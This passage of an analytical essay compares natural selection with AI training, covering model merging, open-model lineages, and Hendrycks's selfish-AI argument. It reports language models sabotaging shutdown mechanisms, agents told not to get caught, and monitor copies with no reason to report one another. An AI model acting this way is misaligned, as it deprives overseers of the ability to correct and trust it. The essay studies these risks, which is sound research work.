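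The developer can avoid this by taking mathematics answers only from the mathematics specialist and shopping answers only from the shopping specialist. Like routing, this requires knowing which teacher is best at what. Gilestro tested a similar principle in a simulation where the child kept each item at the highest strength it had in any parent. With more parents, more of the rare items survived.

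Repeating the cycle adds a further risk, since a model trained only on earlier models' outputs loses rare behaviours by chance. In Gilestro's simplified model, fresh real data counteract this in the way that immigrants restore variety to a small population. If m real examples join a much larger number of generated ones each generation, diversity settles at a fraction of about

2m / (2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One example keeps two-thirds and ten keep 95%, however large the generated sample is. But average diversity can be high while a particular skill disappears. A behaviour found in one real example in 10,000 needs about 10,000 real examples per generation just to have a 63% chance of appearing each time. An image generator also needed about twice as much real data as the simplified model for a comparable result. Variety kept in this way comes from outside and does not depend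 on selection among the models.

The specialists resemble a population during training because each has its own weights and can diverge from the others. But if each is trained on its own assigned task and has a guaranteed place in the final model, the specialists do not compete, and their scores do not depend on how many others have the same skill. The developer decides how many kinds of specialist there are. If the next round starts from the combined model alone, the process is a single lineage with temporary branches.

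In an animal population, each mating adds offspring while many other individuals continue to breed. A developer could come closer to this by keeping the specialists, letting merged models compete with them for places, and drawing the next parents from the whole group. M2N2 does this during its search and favours uncommon skills in its rewards. The population ends when the developer selects one model from the archive and discards the rest.

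## Open models as a population outside the training run

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train them further and publish the result for others to change again. The developer can then no longer end the population by discarding every model except the winner. If some published models have many descendants and others have none, selection between lineages could happen after training, even when each developer trained only one model.

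Much of this activity takes place on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models from the site and studied them as biologists study related organisms.

### Family trees built from labels

Developers who upload a model can add a tag naming the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link models to their parents. The children include fine-tuned versions, adapters, merges and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

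The tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. The original has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the tree reaches five generations. A few models on the site are nearly 40 generations from their founder.

To study inheritance, the researchers used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that lists the model's licence, languages, task, software library and similar facts. They scored how much two texts had in common, counting rare terms more heavily. They did not compare the models' weights or answers. For this analysis they kept only the fine-tuning links, so that each model had at most one parent, like a bacterium produced by division.

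Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which would not happen if each sibling changed at random. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes one at random. Each child still shares nine traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change the same traits in the same way.

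The averages mostly describe the offspring of very popular models because the researchers sampled from all pairs of siblings. A parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs, while a parent with two supplies one.

Most of the changes between parent models and their fine-tuned children run in a consistent direction. About 15% of fine-tuned models list a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, from restrictive company licences towards permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement. Yet when a child of a Gemma-licensed model lists a different licence, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes lean heavily towards English. Their documentation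 is about half as long, and for roughly 30% of derived models it includes a phrase such as "automatically generated".

### Change without selection

Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressure from markets and from the habits of developers. That may be right, but a consistent direction of change is not yet evidence of selection. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, separates two causes:

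change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a model's trait, w is its number of children, w̄ is the average number of children, and Δz is the difference between the children's trait and the parent's. The first term measures selection and is positive when models with more of the trait have more children. The second term measures change during copying.

Suppose half of 100 models have a restrictive licence, the other half have a permissive one, and every model has two children. If 30% of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence and none switch the other way, permissive licences rise from 50% to 65% in one generation. The selection term is zero because every model has the same number of children. The measured changes between parents and children all belong to the second term. To find selection, researchers would have to check whether permissive models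 attract more fine-tuning than restrictive ones of similar age and ability. Laufer and colleagues leave competition and the formation of niches to future work.

Download counts can't fill this gap, because most people who download a model only run it. The most downloaded model on the site was a filter that detects explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

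The trees also depend on what developers choose to report. A model with no parent tag looks like a founder, and two sizes of the same company's model usually count as separate families. Extinction is hard to see because an abandoned model stays on the site, much as a beaten player stayed in AlphaStar's league. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Newer families may have drawn developers away, but the curve would look the same if developers had run out of new uses for an old model.

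People may choose which models to copy for reasons that have little to do with how good the models are. Models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to academic papers, get about 29 times as many downloads as models without one. Laufer and colleagues suggest that one reason could be that people pick models that are already popular and well documented. If popularity itself attracts copying, this would be positive frequency-dependent selection, which removes variety.

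### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between countries may weaken human control until natural selection largely determines which AI agents spread. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential future agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others. Like parasites, they could do this without intending to.

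"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" gives an example in which some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable, and other companies copy it. In another example, one agent is easy to switch off, while a second is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be costly, so the second is more likely to survive. Nobody has to want selfish agents for this to happen, and a few careful developers can't prevent it if less scrupulous agents outcompete theirs.

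Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention and differences in spread. Open models appear to meet all three. They vary in task, language and size. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and Hendrycks also counts imitation and the reuse of training methods as retention. Some models have hundreds of children and most have none, although chance must explain part of that difference.

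But the conditions do not determine which traits will spread. In the Hugging Face data, the closest match to Hendrycks's first example is the loss of licence terms that restrict what people may do with a model. That loss changes a legal label but not the model's behaviour. The terms are lost during copying, so their loss does not show that restricted models have fewer descendants.

### Who does the selecting

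Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected early on that Hendrycks reaches extreme conclusions by verbal argument when he could have adapted some of the many formal models in evolutionary biology and economics.

Such a model would need estimates of both the lax agents' advantage and how well overseers can detect them, because even in the two-type formula the outcome depends on both. Suppose companies copy lax agents 5% more often than strict ones. Without oversight, lax agents take over, as type A did with the same advantage. If overseers catch and withdraw a tenth of the lax agents in each generation before anyone copies them, their relative fitness is 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and they decline. The break-even detection rate is just under 5%.

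In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the related objection that Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including deliberate breeding. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds because they control which dogs reproduce, and they often don't let aggressive dogs breed. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build and release, and will probably try to weed out selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They add that developers borrow improvements from other lineages and often redesign systems in large leaps, which makes AI development less like ordinary biological evolution.

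Hendrycks could answer that a selfish agent might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an agent that deliberately hides selfish aims must already have them. Their reply works against deliberate deception, but selection can also favour agents whose lapses happen to be hard to notice. In the example above, a lax variant that overseers catch only 2% of the time has a relative fitness of about 1.03 and spreads. Boudry and Friederich also point out that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and they know of no good reason to expect that. They do accept that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources would be dangerous.

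The dispute resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their recommendation as central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the dangerous scenario is further away than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh also accept the distinction but argue that regulators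 can't use it until someone defines measurable thresholds.

Open models fall between the two scenarios. Individual developers choose what to copy, as breeders do, but no one sets the criteria for the whole population, and no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A trait that most developers reject can persist in the models of the few who want it. The absolute central control that Müller and colleagues recommend would be hard to reconcile with publishing weights at all.

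### Many models, similar answers

Hendrycks compares a varied population of AIs to a field planted with several kinds of seed, which a single disease is less likely to wipe out. This benefit depends on how differently the models behave, which the number of models doesn't reliably indicate.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions, taken from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They scored how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A score close to 1 means two answers have nearly the same meaning.

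Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of questions. The average for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although three different companies trained them. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching".

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but offer this only as a guide to the scale, since such answers mostly concern different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time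 as a thief. These pairs, taken from answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

| Pairs of answers to the same question | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by embeddings | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 61% |

Some excess similarity therefore remains, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from an experiment that compared answers from the same model. Average similarity scores between different models start at 0.71, about the level for two different ideas, so the evidence that different models produce similar ideas is weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

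Neither group measured how much people's answers would vary. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The missing comparison matters for the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers from the 43 models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. They also collected 750 answers from 15 other models from three companies. Of the answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors, which is very little for 15 models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and time was among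 the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Changing the prompt recovered some variety. When asked to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most language models would write, models gave the most common idea in about 35% of classifiable answers, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A model may therefore be capable of uncommon answers that it seldom gives by default, so similar default answers do not prove that the models have lost their differences.

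### Shared data, distillation and similar rewards

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources, or training on text written by other models, could explain the similarity between companies' models, but they did not test either explanation.

If two companies train on the same web pages, their models have a common ancestor in the data even though their weights have never mixed. Distillation would instead pass a trait from one finished model to another. This can happen deliberately, or by accident when a model's answers end up on web pages that another company collects. The transfer of animal preferences between Pythia and OLMo makes this route plausible, but it does not show that distillation made DeepSeek-V3 resemble GPT-4o.

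Models could also converge because developers reward the same things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the ratings with scores from six reward models, which developers use to judge answers during training. The scores tracked the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model gives one of several equally good answers a higher score, it would push a language model towards that answer. If different companies' reward models favour the same answers, their language models would become more similar without exchanging anything. The Core War champions became more similar across separate runs in roughly this way. Jiang and colleagues did not train models on the scores, so this too remains a possibility.

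Experiments could separate these causes. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same text, add other models' outputs to the training data for some copies, and measure whether those copies' answers become more like the other models' answers. They could also trace unusual phrases through models in order of release. A phrase that spread through one model's outputs should appear in other models only later, whereas a phrase from shared web pages could appear in all of them at about the same time. To test the effect of rewards, they could train models from different companies with the same reward model and then with different ones.

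## What the missing population does to the argument from evolution

Hendrycks's argument concerns selection among many AI lineages, but the evolution argument usually concerns a single training run. People use the latter argument to conclude that training an AI on a goal may not make the AI want that goal, that advanced AI will try to survive and dominate others, and that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace the training meant to control them. Unlike natural selection, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work on a population, and this matters much more for some of these conclusions than for others.

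### Wanting what training rewards

*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The pessimist argues that natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people's motives contain no concept of genetic fitness, and expects an advanced AI's goals to have just as little to do with the score its developers trained it on. The pessimist concedes that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, but denies that the differences affect this conclusion.

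Part of the argument from evolution doesn't depend on selection acting on a population. Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that an optimizer always passes on its own criterion as a goal, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim, whatever process produced it. The optimist in the dialogue agrees, and calls the claim "a really dumb idea".

The argument can work without natural selection. One commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay by Nate Soares, finds the comparison with evolution unhelpful and imagines a designer instead. A hundred thousand years ago, this designer gives humans a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, intending both to make them reproduce. These people would learn to want food, company and whatever else the drives reward. If the world then changed, those wants could stop leading them to reproduce,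 even though no variants had ever competed.

A counterexample shows only that something can happen. The modest version of the argument is that an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may not pursue it in another. A stronger version is that the AI's behaviour will depart from the goal beyond recognition, as human behaviour supposedly has.

It is debatable whether human behaviour has departed that far. People still want to have sex, have children and look after them, and natural selection favoured all three desires. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. But some human drives are abstract and leave the choice of action to reasoning. Curiosity, compassion and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. An old drive can therefore produce new behaviour once new options appear. The same could happen in a mind with no rivals,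 provided it had abstract goals and could work out how to achieve them.

### A target that moves

The stronger version also assumes that natural selection consistently pushed our ancestors towards one target. One objection is that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never such a target.

If a breeder lets every light moth reproduce but only half of the dark ones, the light moths are twice as fit as the dark moths. If the breeder reverses this preference the next year, the dark moths become twice as fit. The fitter type spreads in both years, but it would be odd to call fitness the breeder's aim. Something similar happened to peppered moths in industrial England. Birds spotted light moths more easily on soot-blackened surfaces, so dark moths became common, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner.

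Soot changed the moths' surroundings from outside, but a population's own evolution can also change which traits selection favours. In a field of low bushes, for example, a variant that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours. It takes their light and water and leaves more offspring, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, the trees shade each other and grow wood with resources that once went into fruit. Average fitness has fallen, as it did in the second half of the two-type example, and a plant without a trunk now cannot get enough light to compete.

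Defenders of the evolution argument can reply that the basis for selection stayed constant even as the favoured traits changed. Moths became darker because dark moths survived, not because the preferred colour changed at random. Selection favoured long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, which amounts to a single rule of favouring fur suited to the temperature. Targets can shift in reinforcement learning too, especially when many agents train together. A tactic that beats weak Go players early in training stops earning rewards once every opponent has learned the defence, even though the program is still rewarded for winning.

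The reply works for Go because a program can learn to pursue winning itself, using whatever tactics that currently requires. Our ancestors could not pursue genetic fitness in the same way. An animal with a small brain can't represent the concept, and one with a larger brain might still have done worse by calculating its fitness than by following simple drives. This obstacle comes from the limits of brains and would exist in a population of any size.

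Frequency-dependent selection adds a separate obstacle, because it can reward a trait in one period and its opposite in the next. A model that trains alone on a fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't face such reversals. They may explain some of the gap between human motives and reproduction, and since ordinary fine-tuning lacks them, the case for expecting AI to diverge as far from its training objective is weaker. AlphaStar's league and the interaction between PopuLoRA's teachers and students partly reintroduce them.

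A fixed training target doesn't guarantee that a model learns a matching goal. If the answers that earn reward are always both correct and pleasing to the grader, then "be correct" and "please the grader" fit the training equally well. Which goal the model learns depends on the model itself, the data and the update rule.

### Breeders and hens

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to selective breeding, which may also be a closer match for training than natural selection is, because a breeder chooses both the selection criterion and the environment. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than their breeders.

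The pessimist answers with two cases in which selection failed to produce the intended result. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of restraining their breeding. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

Both failures depend on having neighbours. Suppose four peaceful hens each lay six eggs a week, for a total of 24. If one of them were a bully, she would lay seven and reduce each of the other three to four, for a total of 19. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, although her coop lays five fewer eggs a week. The breeder always selects for egg-laying, but each hen's count depends on how the others behave, and a hen can outrank the others by harming them. A breeder who compared whole coops would reject the bully's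 coop.

Single-lineage training prevents a model from gaining the way the hens did, by harming its rivals. GRPO ranks each answer against others from the same model, but the answers cannot interfere with one another. A model can still cheat without harming rivals, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. If a developer trained several agents in a shared environment and rewarded each for its rank, an agent could gain by harming the others.

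The comparison with breeding understates how much control developers have. A breeder works with variation that already exists and learns little from each animal except whether to breed from it. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every example. The optimist argues that human motives turned out so strange partly because the only feedback from natural selection was which genes spread. Developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, which leaves a model far fewer ways to succeed by accident.

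Two points about training do not involve a population. The first is the pessimist's objection that developers can only train on what looks good to them, so a system can pass every check for the wrong reason. The second is that detailed feedback narrows the range of possible goals only in situations that resemble the training examples.

### Survival without rivals

The absence of a population matters most to the claim that AI will seek survival or dominance. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador trace the drives to survive and dominate to evolutionary competition. AI did not have to compete in that way, so they see no reason for it to have such drives unless people build them in.

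The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others reply that a system can seek to survive without a survival instinct. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if the robot is switched off. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as does acquiring money or computing power. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and has a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. Its expected score is 0.90. If it could disable its off switch first, losing 0.02 points for the delay, its expected score would be 0.98. Disabling the switch raises the score even though the calculation includes no competitors or fear of death, so the problem remains without a population.

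It does assume that the robot foresees the shutdown, has some way to prevent it, and chooses actions by comparing their consequences. A system can be very capable without meeting these conditions. In the discussion of *AI as a science*, one commenter points out that the Go program KataGo can beat him but does nothing to avoid being switched off. He concludes that no single scale of optimizing power determines how hard a system is to shut down. Another commenter says that calculators and well-trained dogs also accept correction, but warns that we have not yet seen an optimizer much more powerful than people or companies.

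KataGo also counts against a simple reading of LeCun and Zador, in which competition produces a survival drive. It learned by playing against itself, so it had an opponent in every game, but both players could only place stones on a board. Competition rewards resistance to shutdown only if a competitor's success depends on staying switched on and its actions can affect whether it stays on.

Language models have a wider range of actions. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere. How often this happened depended on the prompt's wording, including whether it raised the idea of self-preservation.

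This fits Russell's argument, since the models had a task to finish and weren't competing to survive. But it isn't a clean test of what happens without evolutionary competition, because language models learn from text by people, whose ancestors did compete, and that text is full of characters who fight to stay alive. A model could have learned the behaviour from that text, or from later training that rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles.

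A better test would vary what the model would lose by being shut down. If it resists shutdown only while its task is unfinished, the task explains the resistance. If it also resists after finishing, or when shutdown would help with the task, then it has something closer to a drive for survival. Researchers could repeat the comparison with models trained on text with stories about self-preservation removed.

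### What competitive training would add

Instrumental convergence explains why an agent would seek survival better than it explains why one would seek dominance. An agent has to keep operating to carry out almost any plan, but outranking others helps only when they compete for something it needs. Social animals compete constantly, so a desire for status can help them on average even when it achieves nothing on a particular day, whereas a model that trains alone has no rivals to outrank.

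Self-play changes this because, when one player's gain is another's loss, training directly rewards finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiter agents were trained only to do this. In games with hidden information, such as poker, training also rewards misleading opponents. These skills help win games, but they don't amount to a wish to dominate outside them. A developer who trained a model on many such games would have to check whether the habits carried over to tasks where cooperation works better.

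Self-play also need not select for survival. AlphaStar's learners did not have to win to stay in training. PopuLoRA removes the weakest adapters, so it does favour whatever keeps an adapter in the population. But whether an adapter stays depends only on its record of setting and solving problems, which it can't improve by hiding from the replacement rule or by damaging another adapter's weights.

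Selection would be more like nature's if learners could affect the copying. An agent with access to the computers that run its training might alter a rival's score or save extra copies of its own weights. Agents that did this, even by accident, would leave more copies without needing to reason about survival. Selection can favour self-preservation in something as simple as a bacterium, whereas instrumental convergence requires foresight. LeCun and Zador are right that single-lineage training lacks the route to a survival drive through selection, but instrumental convergence could still produce one.

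### A leap in capability

Some people expect AI's abilities to jump suddenly and its good behaviour to break down at the same time, because something like this seems to have happened to humans. Our brains changed slowly, then civilisation transformed the planet in an instant by evolutionary standards. Pope argues that the human leap had a special cause that AI training lacks.

His explanation starts with animals' knowledge, nearly all of which is lost when they die. The members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps during their lives. Differences in their reproductive success then make one small change to the mix of genes, and the next generation starts again.

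Pope estimates the mismatch by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, one person's brain would make about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. The leap came when human culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned, which earlier species had lost at death. Even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes did.

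An AI model keeps in its weights what it learned from one batch of text when it moves on to the next. Developers also put most of their computing power into training the model, and relatively little into searching for better ways to train. Pope therefore doesn't think a sudden change could release an untapped reserve a billion times larger than what developers already use.

One commenter on *AI as a science* writes that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Genes set up the brain's learning process and its innate rewards, and the mind then develops through experience. For example, someone comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. On this view, fine-tuning resembles learning within one person's lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Like fine-tuning, lifetime learning has no population, because it changes a single brain in place.

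The process Pope describes needs a population because natural selection works only through differences in how many offspring individuals leave. But the waste comes from losing what was learned in one round before the next begins, which can happen with or without a population. Population-based training has many competing learners, yet it preserves what the winners have learned by copying their weights. A developer could create the bottleneck with a single lineage by repeatedly training a model for a long time, making one small change to its starting settings, and erasing the rest of what it learned.

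One reply to Pope is that AI may be about to acquire its own version of culture. He accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out training data that taught them new skills. The first resembles people working out how to teach other people, and the second resembles a society producing books and lessons for its children. If such mechanisms made humans so powerful so quickly, the human case is still a warning about AI.

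Pope thinks the resemblance is limited. Humans did not redesign their brains during their rise, and neither mechanism would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster. He also distinguishes a fast rise in ability from a breakdown in good behaviour. As far as he can tell, techniques for making models helpful and honest have continued to work as people found better ways to train models, and AI systems doing research would add more improvements of the same kind. This is weaker evidence that the techniques will keep working if AI systems discover methods quite unlike the ones people have used.

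The two sides also disagree about what the human leap is evidence for. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to a general law that learning systems make sudden leaps. If the human leap was certain under the law and had only a 10% chance without it, observing the leap raises the law's probability to 91%. If the loss of knowledge at death and the arrival of culture would have produced the leap even without the law, the probability stays at 50%. Pope's explanation makes the leap nearly certain without a general law, so for him the leap is almost no evidence about AI. His critics can accept his account of human history and still argue that AI research may create a new way of passing on knowledge, but their evidence would then have to come from AI research.

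### Does selection approximate gradient descent?

All three disputes depend on how similar natural selection and gradient descent are. *Genes did misalignment first* calls them analogous and cites conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which they are equivalent.

In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent produces an exact copy of itself and a copy with a tiny random mutation, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to win. Suppose the mutation is equally likely to be a step north, south, east or west. Fitness rises to the north and doesn't change from east to west. Against the exact copy, the northern mutant wins 60% of the time, the southern one 40%, and the other two 50%.

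The average movement north is then (0.6 − 0.4)/4, or 0.05 of a step. The average movement east is (0.5 − 0.5)/4, which is 0. Blind mutation followed by selection therefore moves uphill on average, in the direction gradient descent would calculate. It is much slower, because a model with a billion weights has a billion directions to try and a random mutation rarely points the right way.

Sourbut's result assumes that fitness never depends on time or on other individuals, which excludes frequency dependence. It also assumes that genomes vary continuously, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that the population has only one or two members. Sourbut thinks real natural selection resembles gradient descent locally, but as a whole looks more like self-play combined with population-based training.

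"Equivalent" is also a strong word for what the model shows. In the usual form of gradient descent, randomness comes from which training examples the network happens to see. If two weights respond to the same feature of the data, chance will push them in the same direction. Random mutations aren't linked to the data in this way, so in the model the two weights vary independently. Gradient descent and the modeled evolution move in the same direction on average, but their fluctuations and step sizes differ.

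Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives a closer match for organisms that reproduce asexually. He divides a large population into lineages and follows one. Selection pushes the lineage's average genome up the fitness gradient, and the variety within the lineage acts like a learning rate, because selection can move a group faster when its members differ more. Chance also moves the average, and Grimmer proves that its contribution must follow a fixed rule. To a first approximation, the rule is

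W = μ²I − (V_next − V_now)

where W is the variance of the random movement, μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each direction, I treats all directions alike, and V is the variance within the lineage before and after the step.

With one direction and μ² = 0.04, the rule divides 0.04 of new variance between the variance within the lineage and random movement of the lineage's average. If the variance within the lineage grows from 1.00 to 1.01, the other 0.03 must appear as random movement of the average. If the variance within the lineage doesn't change, all 0.04 goes into that movement.

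Grimmer shows that gradient descent with this kind of noise faithfully simulates an evolving lineage. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, does so only after a change to its momentum, the part that carries earlier updates forward. The proof works because asexual lineages never exchange genes, so one can divide the population in any way without tracking mixing between the parts.

A population of this kind corresponds to many noisy training runs, while single-lineage training follows only one of them. Grimmer's fitness function can change between generations. But if it changes because of what other lineages do, as in Ara-2, simulating one lineage correctly requires tracking the others too.

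### When a population splits

Sourbut also models a larger population, in which many mutations spread at once and individuals exchange genes. The model assumes that all individuals' genes eventually mix, which rules out speciation. With fixed fitness, each mutation then either spreads to the whole population or disappears, and the population as a whole moves toward higher fitness.

One critic objects that a population spread over a neural network's possible weights would not stay together. If the model's error is pictured as height, training runs downhill, and a population could start on a ridge between two valleys. If each step multiplies a member's distance from the ridge by 1.1, two members that start 0.01 to either side will be about 2.3 apart after 50 steps, on opposite slopes. With a great many dimensions there are many such ridges, so the critic expects the population to divide repeatedly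 until it looks like a collection of separate training runs.

Mixing the two members would be harmful at that point, because a model halfway between them sits on the ridge. The error barriers that Frankle and colleagues measured are consistent with this, but the barriers disappeared when the models shared the early part of training. Members of a population of fine-tuned models might therefore be able to mix without harm for much longer.

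Sourbut and his critic both treat speciation as a real difference between natural selection and a single run of gradient descent, but they disagree about its relevance because they are asking different questions. The critic asks whether a model of selection describes what a population would do on a network's landscape, and a model that assumes populations cannot split does not. Sourbut mainly asks whether selection for success can produce something that does not want success. That could be answered by looking at any one branch, so he considers speciation irrelevant to predicting what a trained network will be like, though he thinks self-play and other interactions between learners could matter a good deal.

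Sourbut's position is reasonable for the claim about goals, but it doesn't cover everything people infer from evolution. A single training run reaches only one solution, so it doesn't show the developer what goals a run that reached a neighboring solution would have produced. Several runs would show whether the same training tends to produce the same goals or the result depends on chance.

### The same flaw in every copy

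A model trained without rivals cannot benefit from exploiting their weaknesses, which removes one way it could learn to exploit others. After training, however, a developer may run thousands of copies of it at once, all with the same defects.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing badly on a certain kind of request. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the failures are independent. If the systems fail independently, the actual number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If a single shared flaw would make them all fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

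Shared flaws also weaken supervision. If each of two systems misses a problem with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r p(1 − p)

If each system misses a problem 10% of the time, two independent systems both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. At a correlation of 1, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second system adds nothing. Copies of one model fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. They sample their words at random and may have different instructions, so one copy can catch another's occasional mistake. They are much less likely to catch a mistake that their shared weights produce nearly every time.

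A single lineage is easier to repair, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct it once and replace every copy. In a varied population, the same repair might work for some members and damage others. Easier repair is less of an advantage if the flaw does harm before anyone finds it, and flaws are harder to notice in identical copies because no copy behaves differently enough to make the flaw in the others stand out.

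Peers can restrain one another as well as catch mistakes. An ape much cleverer than the rest of its group could spend its time scheming against them, but among equally clever apes it would have to worry about what they thought of it and what they might do together. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about the origin of empathy and friendship relies on similar pressure. Single-lineage training applies no such pressure. A developer can reward considerate behaviour directly, but that leaves the uncertainty about goals, which exists with or without a population.

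Copies of a model could restrain each other if they had conflicting aims. In self-play, identical weights control both sides of a game and each side still tries to win, so sharing weights doesn't by itself make copies cooperate. But if training has given the model a goal about the world, not just about the success of whichever copy is acting, all the copies share that goal. A copy that monitors another may then have no reason to report what it sees.

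A monitor from a separate lineage would be less likely to share the goal or the blind spot, but this can't be taken for granted because different companies' models resemble each other. Developers can check by planting the same known problems for both models and counting how often they miss the same ones. If each model misses 10% of the problems and both miss the same 1%, they are failing independently on those problems. If both miss the same 8%, the second model catches only a fifth of the problems the first one misses.
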